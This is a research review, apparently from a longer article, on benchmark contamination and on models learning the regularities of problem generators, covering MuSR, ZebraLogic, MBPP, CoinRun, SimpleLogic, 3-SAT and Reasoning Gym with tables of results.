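|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Original stories | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New details for one fact | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New details for all the innocent suspect's facts | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Most similar texts in Olmo's fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |

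The two halves differ by less than a point in every row, so the model gained almost nothing from having seen a particular story. Nearly all of its 21-point gain came from something the stories share. The researchers could measure this template leakage directly because they knew which stories they had added, and they found nothing like MuSR in the rest of Olmo's post-training data or in a 1% sample of its pre-training data. With GSM-Symbolic and the altered MATH problems, researchers mostly had to infer any leakage from differences in scores.

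The result also shows that a small public-fresh gap can be misleading. An evaluator who compared the two halves of MuSR would find a gap of 0.6 points and might wrongly conclude that the model was clean. In the earlier formula, gap = m(1 − s) + d, training raised s from 0.66 to about 0.87 and left m close to zero, so the gap was small.

Olmo may have learned the murder rule, since GPT-4 gained about as much from an explanation of the rule and one solved example as Olmo did from training. It could also have learned cruder cues. For instance, only innocent suspects get an irrelevant suspicious fact, so a model could learn to treat such a fact as a sign of innocence. If the rule accounts for most of the gain, stating it in every prompt should bring the trained and untrained models' scores much closer together.

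The gain also depended on which model wrote the solutions. Olmo scored 86% to 87% after training on solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries. With solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, Olmo scored 81% to 83%. A leak of the stories without worked solutions might therefore raise scores less.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalization for this pattern, in which the model improves on unseen problems from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The evidence that Olmo improves on the same benchmark is strong, but the evidence that it doesn't improve on related ones is weaker. Olmo scores close to chance on True Detective, and a model that can barely begin a task may stay at chance even after its reasoning has improved. Its scores on six other benchmarks changed by at most 1.4 points, but those benchmarks mostly test school science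 and common sense, so better detective work would be unlikely to affect the scores. MuSR's two other kinds of problem would make a closer control, since they are also long stories by GPT-4 but follow different rules.

### ZebraLogic and MBPP

The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 ZebraLogic puzzles and with 210 problems from MBPP, a set of short, human-written Python exercises. For ZebraLogic, they made semantic duplicates by paraphrasing the puzzles, shuffling the clues and substituting new categories, such as shapes for colors. For MBPP, the duplicates were different programs that solve the same exercises. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval.

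| Benchmark and training material | Half used for training | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, original puzzles | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic, shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
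| MBPP, original exercises | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, different programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on half of the original ZebraLogic puzzles raised the score on the other half by 6.5 points, only a little more than twice the standard error for 500 puzzles. Training on semantic duplicates didn't raise the score, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the alterations also changed the teacher's written reasoning, which made the training data too different from the test.

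Another likely reason is that a zebra puzzle has no hidden rule. The text gives every constraint, and the hard part is searching through the possibilities without making a mistake, a skill that 500 examples may not be enough to teach. Olmo had also already been trained on similar puzzles. *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers' report, lists about 160,000 logic puzzles among the fine-tuning examples, and the search of its training data found many easy zebra puzzles.

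The flat control is weak evidence in this case, because a model could become much better at logic puzzles of every kind without learning any school science.

MBPP gave a different result. Training on the original exercises mostly produced memorization, with a gain of 16.6 points on the half used for training and 2.4 on the other. Training on different programs for the same exercises produced more than shallow generalization, raising both halves by 7 to 9 points and HumanEval by 11.7 points, or about 19 of its 164 problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an earlier version of the study, guess that the duplicates were varied enough to force the model to learn something more general. The comments in the programs may also have helped. The researchers had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain each line in a comment above it, and a model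 that learns to do this works out each step before writing it. The HumanEval gain is only about twice its standard error, so some of it could be luck.

### ZebraLogic's published file in Olmo's training data

The researchers had planned to treat half of ZebraLogic as unseen, but Olmo's reinforcement learning had already included at least 49.5% of the benchmark, and at least 70% of the puzzles with four or more houses and four or more attributes. The model had therefore already trained on many puzzles in the supposedly unseen half, which makes the 6.5-point gain harder to interpret.

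The leak shows that a generator gives little protection once its output becomes a fixed file. Someone can copy 1,000 published puzzles as easily as 1,000 handwritten ones. The program could have generated a fresh set for every evaluation, which would have removed the exact copies but not practice on the template. Some researchers now provide that practice on purpose. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) trains models on 20,000 zebra puzzles from a public generator.

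*Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.0% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning on examples, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first increase to better reasoning, since they found no duplicates in the preference data, and say that the second, of 4.5 points, probably came from the leaked puzzles.

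That second attribution is uncertain. The same stage of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 20.4% to 32.5%, so a rise of 4.5 points on a reasoning test could have happened without the leak. The model also can't have memorized everything that leaked, or it would have scored at least 49.5%. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model sees only the reward for its own answers, not the solution, so it can't learn the answer to a leaked puzzle until it has found that answer itself. The leak was heaviest among the large puzzles, which small models rarely solve.

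### Semantic duplicates that filters miss

Olmo's developers checked their filtering by training the base model with random rewards. None of their benchmark scores improved, which they took as evidence that the filtering had worked. But the check came before the stage of training that contained the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles, and it would not reveal template leakage in any case.

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the methods described in nine model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method a developer named looks for matching text, typically a shared run of 10 to 20 words or tokens. The release for Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning but doesn't explain it.

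To look for duplicates by meaning, the researchers converted benchmark problems and about 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are about similar things. A language model then classified the closest matches as duplicates or not, and the researchers checked 190 of these classifications by hand. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP test problem and of 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

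Many of these pairs share almost no wording. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. Among the duplicates that the researchers sorted by type, 43% for MBPP and 63% for Codeforces were different problems with the same algorithm. No text filter could be expected to catch such pairs, which helps explain why standard filters removed so few of the duplicates.

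It is debatable whether all of these should count as contamination. Finding the stretch with the largest sum is a textbook technique, and a student who used it to solve the binary-string exercise would get credit for applying it. On Codeforces, the judge counted a training problem as a duplicate if it revealed an important part of a test problem's solution, but human contestants prepare by studying such problems. The 76% is therefore best read as the share of test problems whose main idea appears elsewhere in the data, not as the share that leaked in the ordinary sense.

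### A test at a realistic rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exposes a model to more of them than it would normally encounter. To design a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. About 40% of the 0.1% of training examples that most closely matched an MBPP problem were true duplicates, so roughly 4 in 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001) duplicate any given MBPP problem.

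They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. Another version of the data used four exact copies of each mystery instead. They then trained three base models for ten passes over the data and had each model answer every question 20 times.

| Base model | Material added | Duplicated half | Other half | Difference |
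|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | None | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Semantic duplicates | 69.4 | 62.4 | 7.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Exact copies | 75.5 | 51.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.4 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Semantic duplicates | 73.6 | 68.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exact copies | 99.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 62.3 | 63.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Semantic duplicates | 77.6 | 74.7 | 2.9 |
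| Qwen3.5-9B | Exact copies | 100.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 |

Compared with clean training, semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen mysteries in the other half by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points, about as much as exact copies did or more. They are hard to notice because they opened a gap of only 3 to 7 points between the two halves (last column), which is within the range of chance for halves of 125 questions. Exact copies opened a gap of 24 to 34 points, which an evaluator would see at once.

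The result is better supported for the Qwen models than for Olmo. After five passes, the contaminated Olmo did no better on unseen mysteries than the clean one. After ten passes it did better, but partly because the clean model's score had dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. The contaminated Qwen3 model also improved modestly on True Detective, so its generalization may not have been entirely shallow.

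The word "realistic" also needs qualifying, because the rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are the kind programmers often write and post. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Their evidence that natural duplicates are common therefore comes from a different benchmark than their evidence of shallow generalization. On MBPP, where duplicates do occur naturally, training on them also helped with HumanEval.

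Leaks during pre-training may also have different effects from leaks during fine-tuning. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers pre-trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text that contained copies of the MATH test. Their scores rose through memorization rather than generalization. MATH problems require many different methods, so copies of them may offer no single recipe like MuSR's. *The Contamination Paradox* cites evidence that leaked test items have little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as leading models commonly are. Leading models also have less to gain. Claude Opus 4.5 already solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries, so template leakage could add at most 8.4 points to its score.

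### Control benchmarks, and whether practice is a fault

Spiesberger and colleagues advise evaluators to report, alongside each main benchmark, a second one from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. Their own controls show why such a benchmark is hard to choose. True Detective was too difficult for Olmo, and ARC-Challenge was too different from logic puzzles. HumanEval was suitable, and it was the only control whose score changed.

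They also recommend benchmarks that keep changing or draw new items at random from a growing pool. Their MuSR result suggests that the pool needs new kinds of problem, not just more instances of an old template.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own project, that developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks if they can cover every common task in training. On this view, a model that has practiced the kind of problem people will give it is a better model, and its test score is accurate for those problems. The researchers accept part of this but reply that developers should then disclose that the test resembles the training data, since people usually read a benchmark score as evidence about new problems. They add that even very good coverage of known tasks may not substitute for the ability to handle new ones.

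The objection is convincing for MBPP, because people do ask models to filter lists and count characters, and practice on such exercises seems to have made Olmo better at programming problems from another source. It is much less convincing for MuSR, because users don't need a model to tell which of two fictional suspects was assigned all three incriminating facts. Sprague and colleagues wrote those stories to test whether a model can draw commonsense conclusions from a long text. Olmo's 21-point gain would matter to a user only if it carried over to other long texts. The researchers used only one related test, which couldn't show whether it did because the test was too hard for Olmo.

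## CoinRun, Procgen and SimpleLogic: learning the regularities of a generator

Every murderer in MuSR has a means, a motive and an opportunity, so new stories can't show whether a model follows mysteries in general or has only learned that rule. Other generators have regularities, including some that their designers never noticed. Such regularities are one form of distribution narrowness, which means that a generator includes only a small or regular part of the problems that a skill should cover. Experiments from 2018 to 2022 show this clearly because the researchers generated all the practice problems themselves. They trained game-playing programs and a small language model, all far weaker than current systems. Later researchers have applied the same idea to large language models.

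### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The player, called the agent, is a neural network that receives the screen image, chooses moves and learns from rewards. It starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt.

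A seed determines each level. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so an agent given a random seed each time will almost never see the same level twice.

At the time, researchers usually tested agents on the same levels used for training. Cobbe and colleagues instead trained agents on different numbers of levels, giving each agent the same total playing time, and tested them on new levels. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

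| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The agent relied heavily on memorization when trained on 100 levels, but with 16,000 it played new levels as well as the ones it had trained on. The number of levels needed varies by game. In a maze game from the same study, the gap in performance between training mazes and new ones was still 5.6 points with 32,000 training mazes and closed only at around 128,000.

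*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. In another experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. They got through the first several levels of most games and seemed to be making progress, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

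These results strongly support using generated levels instead of fixed ones. But the training and test levels came from the same generator, so a zero gap shows only that an agent can play that generator's levels.

### The moved coin

CoinRun's levels vary in many ways, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not aiming for the wall either. Other agents were trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and they also went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere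 else.

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right and an agent that looks for the coin get the same score on every level, so testing them on more of these levels cannot tell them apart. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* had already reported the general problem in 2018. Its experiments found that generated levels can prevent overfitting to particular levels but lead to overfitting to the generator's distribution.

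A test with moved coins also needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* trained an agent on 100,000 standard levels. The agent got the moved coin 59.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 55.5% for getting it by accident. The paper suggests that the agent did not seek out the coin, and that it did slightly better than the baseline because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

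Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level. The maze agents needed more variety in training, and kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

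An evaluator could easily overlook such exceptions in an average score. If 2% of test levels have moved coins and an agent misses 45% of those, its overall score falls by only 0.9 percentage points, so the evaluator has to score the exceptions separately.

### SimpleLogic: the same problems drawn in two ways

Moving the coin creates levels that the original generator could not produce. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure on problems from the same set of possible problems as the training data. Their SimpleLogic problems list some facts and rules about Alice and ask whether a statement follows. Suppose that Alice is kind, that kind people are calm, and that people who are both calm and smart are proud. It doesn't follow that Alice is proud, because nothing shows that she is smart. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so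 the model needs no outside knowledge. A problem has up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules and takes up to six reasoning steps.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018. They first showed that BERT was large enough for the task by working out settings for its weights that solve every SimpleLogic problem. They then drew training problems with two samplers, meaning two procedures for choosing which problems to generate:

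- **Rule-priority** draws the facts and rules at random, then works out which adjectives apply to Alice.
- **Label-priority** first decides at random which adjectives apply, then draws facts and rules that fit.

Either sampler can produce every SimpleLogic problem, but with different probabilities. Each supplied 560,000 examples, split equally across solution lengths of zero to six steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

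| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each model did well on its own sampler and much worse on the other. A difference in difficulty between the samplers can't explain both drops. At six steps, the first model lost 38.2 points when it switched to label-priority problems, and the second lost 29.8 when it switched away from them. If label-priority problems were harder by some number of points, that would increase the first loss and reduce the second by the same amount, so the effect cancels out in the average loss of 34 points.

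The second model also did worse on two-step problems than on six-step ones, whereas a model that worked through the rules should do worse on longer problems.

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on both kinds of problem, and it scored almost perfectly on both. But when they modified the label-priority sampler to allow more alternative proofs, its accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.6% to 55.2%. So a model that passes a test built with a second sampler may still fail one built with a third, especially if it has trained on the second.

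### How counting rules can replace reasoning

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a simple cue, the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "yes".

A small example shows how strong this cue can be. Suppose that Alice is kind and the question is whether she is proud. The only other adjective is calm, and each rule leads from one adjective to another, so there are six possible rules. Alice is proud if the problem includes "kind people are proud", or both "kind people are calm" and "calm people are proud". Counting the possible combinations gives these chances:

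| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice is proud | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, someone who answers "yes" whenever there are at least three rules will be right 85% of the time without reading any of them.

In the rule-priority data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. To check whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version in which half the answers were "yes" for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original model scored 95.5% on the ordinary rule-priority data but 88.3% on the balanced data. A new model trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original. BERT had evidently used the number of rules. The new model probably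 learned other cues too, because it still scored 26 points lower on label-priority problems than on balanced ones.

Removing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share q of the problems with some feature have the answer "yes", and q is more than half, balancing them means discarding "yes" problems until only 2(1 − q) of the total remain. The generator must therefore produce

1 / (2(1 − q))

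times as many problems to end up with the same number. For one combination of the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length, q was 0.991, which requires about 56 times as many problems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly remove every such cue from training data. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) uses their result to argue that benchmarks can't reliably measure language models' reasoning. The argument is weaker for testing than for training, because an evaluator doesn't have to remove every cue and can learn a lot from a second test in which the likely cues no longer predict the answer.

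### Building a second sampler

Suppose a model relies on a cue for a share c of problems and solves the rest properly. The cue gives the right answer with probability a under the first sampler and b under the second, and the second sampler's problems are harder by d points. The model's score then drops by

c(a − b) + d.

If both sets of problems come from the same sampler, a equals b and d is zero, so the expected drop is zero no matter how many problems the evaluator generates. With a second sampler, the evaluator has to make b much lower than a while keeping d small, or estimate d with a solver that doesn't use the cue.

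The evaluator can look for b by asking what shortcut would work on the first sampler. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to tell which points in a network are connected by a path. The models were almost perfect on new random networks, but got almost none completely right when the network was made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every point links to every other. They had learned to predict that points with many links are connected to each other. This usually works in a random network, but in two separate groups of ten, every point has nine links and just over half of all pairs are unconnected.

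The models were large enough to handle the chains, so the problem was the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained a model only on networks with paths short enough for it to trace, it learned the real method. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found something similar for a task in which a model picks the next step on a route. Simple random networks rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them failed when it had to look further. A model trained on an even mix of short and long searches did almost perfectly with all three samplers tested. This result is more hopeful than SimpleLogic's, but it held only for small networks. Larger networks were harder to learn, and using larger models didn't help.

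Another approach is to make right and wrong answers look alike. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator that builds a complete proof for every option in a multiple-choice question, then breaks all but one by removing a fact or rule or reversing part of it. A model then can't find the answer by picking the only option that the facts seem to be about. These changes may still leave fainter cues, such as a missing fact that makes one proof slightly shorter than the others.

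### Large language models on second samplers

Outsiders rarely know what a large language model was trained on, so they can't say which sampler is the familiar one, but they can still compare scores. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for finding routes through networks. On the hard part of NLGraph, an existing benchmark of random networks, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%. These networks count as hard because they have many points, but they also have so many links that the average route takes fewer than two steps. Adding points at the same density doesn't change this. By the formula the paper uses, the average is 1.8 steps for 26 points and 1.6 for 1,000.

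Their own generator, DeepRD, controls how many steps, from 2 to 800, a solver must look ahead to tell which first move is right. Accuracy fell abruptly once the number was large enough. The drop shows that NLGraph covered only the easy end of the skill, but it doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, because the DeepRD problems are harder by design. The researchers also found that most problems drawn from real networks and proofs fall within the range the models handle well.

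Language models seem to transfer less well to graphs of a different size than to graphs of a different kind. *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024) trained models on one set of generated graphs and tested them on another. The models met the study's standard for strong transfer in 10 of 16 comparisons across generator types and degrees of clustering, but in only 2 of 8 across sizes.

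In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on 3-SAT, a logic task with a cue much like SimpleLogic's. A 3-SAT problem lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets them all. In large random problems, the answer is nearly always yes with well under 4.26 conditions per variable and nearly always no with well over 4.26. The random problems in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) have the same regularity.

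Most of the models didn't even use this cue. They nearly always answered yes, so on problems with 75 variables their accuracy was close to perfect at 3.5 conditions per variable and close to zero at 5. An evaluator who had generated only problems with 3.5 conditions per variable would have mistaken the high scores for skill.

To rule out both shortcuts, Zhang, Chen and Chen made matched pairs. They took a problem with no solution and made it solvable by changing part of a condition or deleting the condition entirely. A model got credit only if it answered both versions correctly. Always answering yes scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right, while models without special training in reasoning typically got less than 20%. On 2-SAT, an easier task with two variables per condition, GPT-5 still did well with up to 50 variables.

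GPT-5 therefore passes the matched-pair test on small problems, though with 70 pairs its 79% score could be off by about 10 points. Its score fell to 35% on 3-SAT with 50 variables, but only about a fifth of those runs finished in time, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of long searches more than the use of shortcuts.

GPT-5 did much worse when the 25-variable problems were rewritten as questions about networks, getting about 27% of pairs right. The rewritten problems are logically equivalent but may be much longer. In the textbook conversion, a problem with 25 variables and 90 conditions becomes a network with 320 points.

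The clearest pass is in planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They also made a version of the tasks that replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved in the study's 2026 revision.

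| System | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

After the renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%. The conventional planner doesn't use the names, and its score didn't change, which confirms that the renamed tasks are no harder in themselves.

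Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure, even without the names. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because with the names replaced it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four. However, replacing names removes only the cues in the wording. Both versions contain the same tasks, generated with the settings of a 2023 planning competition, so a model that had learned a regularity in the competition's generators would do equally well on both.

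## Reasoning Gym: a public generator used for both testing and training

A model is most likely to learn a generator's regularities if its developer trains it on that generator. Reasoning Gym, a free library of more than 100 generators, makes such training easy, and its creators built it for both training and testing. NVIDIA has since used it to train a large open model. In experiments with this library and two bigger collections, training on the generated tasks often raised scores on outside tests, though usually by only a few points. Training on the library also makes a high score on it hard to interpret.

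### From seed to checked answer

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes generators for algebra, geometry, logic, games and several other fields. Each generator has a verifier and up to three kinds of settings. Difficulty settings, such as the number of points in a network, control how much work a problem takes. Structural settings, such as the depth of a proof, change the kind of problem. Stylistic settings, such as the variable names, change only the presentation.

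The library's guide, *Reasoning Gym*, gives the example of a task in which a model counts animals' legs. The user asks for ten questions with seed 42. For the third question, the generator picks one crab, two lobsters, one human, one cow and one bee. It adds up the legs, 10 + 20 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 42, and returns the question, the answer and a record of the animals. The verifier then compares the model's reply with the stored answer and gives a score of 1 if they match.

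### Can a model memorize the instances?

Stojanovski and colleagues write that the library "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. Some of the generators have too few possible questions to avoid repeats. By default, the prime factorization task picks a number from 2 to 1,000, which allows only 999 different questions, so any set of 1,000 must contain a repeat.

Such repeats can occur in experiments. *GVPO++* (2026), which introduces a training algorithm, trained a small model on 250 questions from each of the library's 104 tasks and tested it on 10 more from each. If the factorization task used its default range and was equally likely to pick any number in it, each of that task's test questions had a 22% chance of also being in the training set.

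Many other tasks have far more instances than anyone could collect, but that doesn't prevent template leakage. *GVPO++* presents its results as a test of generalizability, but a model trained on all 104 tasks only has to generalize to new numbers, words and grids.

### Scores before the library became training material

On the library's hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. Models without special training in reasoning scored lower, with Llama 4 Maverick at 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B at 20.3%. The top two models came out in January 2025, four months before the paper, so they probably weren't trained on the library, though they may well have been trained on similar puzzles.

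Most scores were lower on the hard settings than on the easy ones. o3-mini's score fell by 71.9 points on code tasks and 33.8 on graph tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of reasoning robustly, but harder problems lower any solver's score. The code category has only two tasks, and for one puzzle the "hard" setting lowers the difficulty parameter from 10 to 5.

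Comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The closest results come from *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of generated tasks with images. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 73.1 on it, and the best open model averaged 36.2. Gemini scored only 40.1 on the ARC-style tasks, in which a model works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. Because Gym-V's tasks are different, these scores don't show how much models have improved on Reasoning Gym.

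### Who trains on it

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a 120-billion-parameter model, lists Reasoning Gym among the model's training material. NVIDIA trained the model in 21 environments that each supply tasks and score the answers. The company first removed problems the model already solved consistently, then arranged the rest by difficulty.

The library's *Reasoning Gym* guide lists other users, including NVIDIA's earlier ProRL project, Nous Research's training system Atropos and Prime Intellect's open dataset SYNTHETIC-2. It also lists OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark from Meta, so evaluators are testing models with a library that developers train on. A listing shows only that a project used the library, not that it trained a released model on every task. OpenEnv's *Reasoning Gym Environment* makes training more convenient by packaging the library so that a developer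 supplies only a task name, a seed and the number of questions.

Developers differ in how much they disclose about their training data. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) names the five public datasets behind its training environments. Its researchers chose a fully documented starting model over Qwen3, whose developers describe their training data only at a high level. A developer that doesn't mention Reasoning Gym may still have used it.

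Two newer collections extend the practice. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) has 400 generators, many adapted from programming contests. Each starts with its easiest problems and moves up a level whenever the model solves at least 90% of the hardest ones so far. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 520 generators for problems with images. In one problem, the model sees a triangle with angles of 55° and 70° and must find the third, which takes one step of deduction. The same generator's hardest problems take four steps.

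Yang and colleagues argue that their approach leaves no fixed set of problems for a later model to train on. That is true, but it could still train on the generators.

### Transfer within the library

Stojanovski and colleagues tested whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on several tasks from one category, then tested it on a task they had left out. Its score rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% on algorithmic tasks and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. It also rose from 40.3% to 42.3% on cognition tasks, such as reading words drawn with symbols, and from 0% to 3.3% in games.

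The researchers see the result in games as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities. But each test had only 50 problems, so 3.3% means an average of fewer than two problems solved per run.

They then trained the model on one category and tested it on others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithmic tasks | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
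|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC-like tasks | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons, some by more than 20 points. Two of the three losses, of 2.3 and 2.2 points, were on ARC-like tasks. Practice in following a stated procedure may not help a model discover an unstated rule, but these scores were so close to zero that a loss would be hard to measure.

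The gain in algebra after training on games is odd, because the model learned little about games. The model may have learned how to present an answer. During training, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned up to 0.2 more. The table counts only correct answers, but a verifier may reject a correct answer that it can't find in the reply. Rewarding format alone clearly helped a larger Qwen2.5 model in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A control model rewarded only for format would show how much of the transfer comes from reasoning, but Stojanovski and colleagues don't report one.

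### Transfer to outside benchmarks

The researchers also trained two small models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on GSM8K and MATH.

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | MATH, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 → 77.6 | 45.1 → 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 → 76.7 | 48.5 → 58.2 |

Only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance. Llama's 1.1-point gain is little more than one standard error. The 0.5-point gains on GSM8K amount to six or seven of its 1,319 questions, and even these could come from template leakage, because the library includes a generator called gsm_symbolic and the GSM-Symbolic templates come from 100 GSM8K test questions. If that generator was among the arithmetic tasks used for training, the models were trained on variants of test questions.

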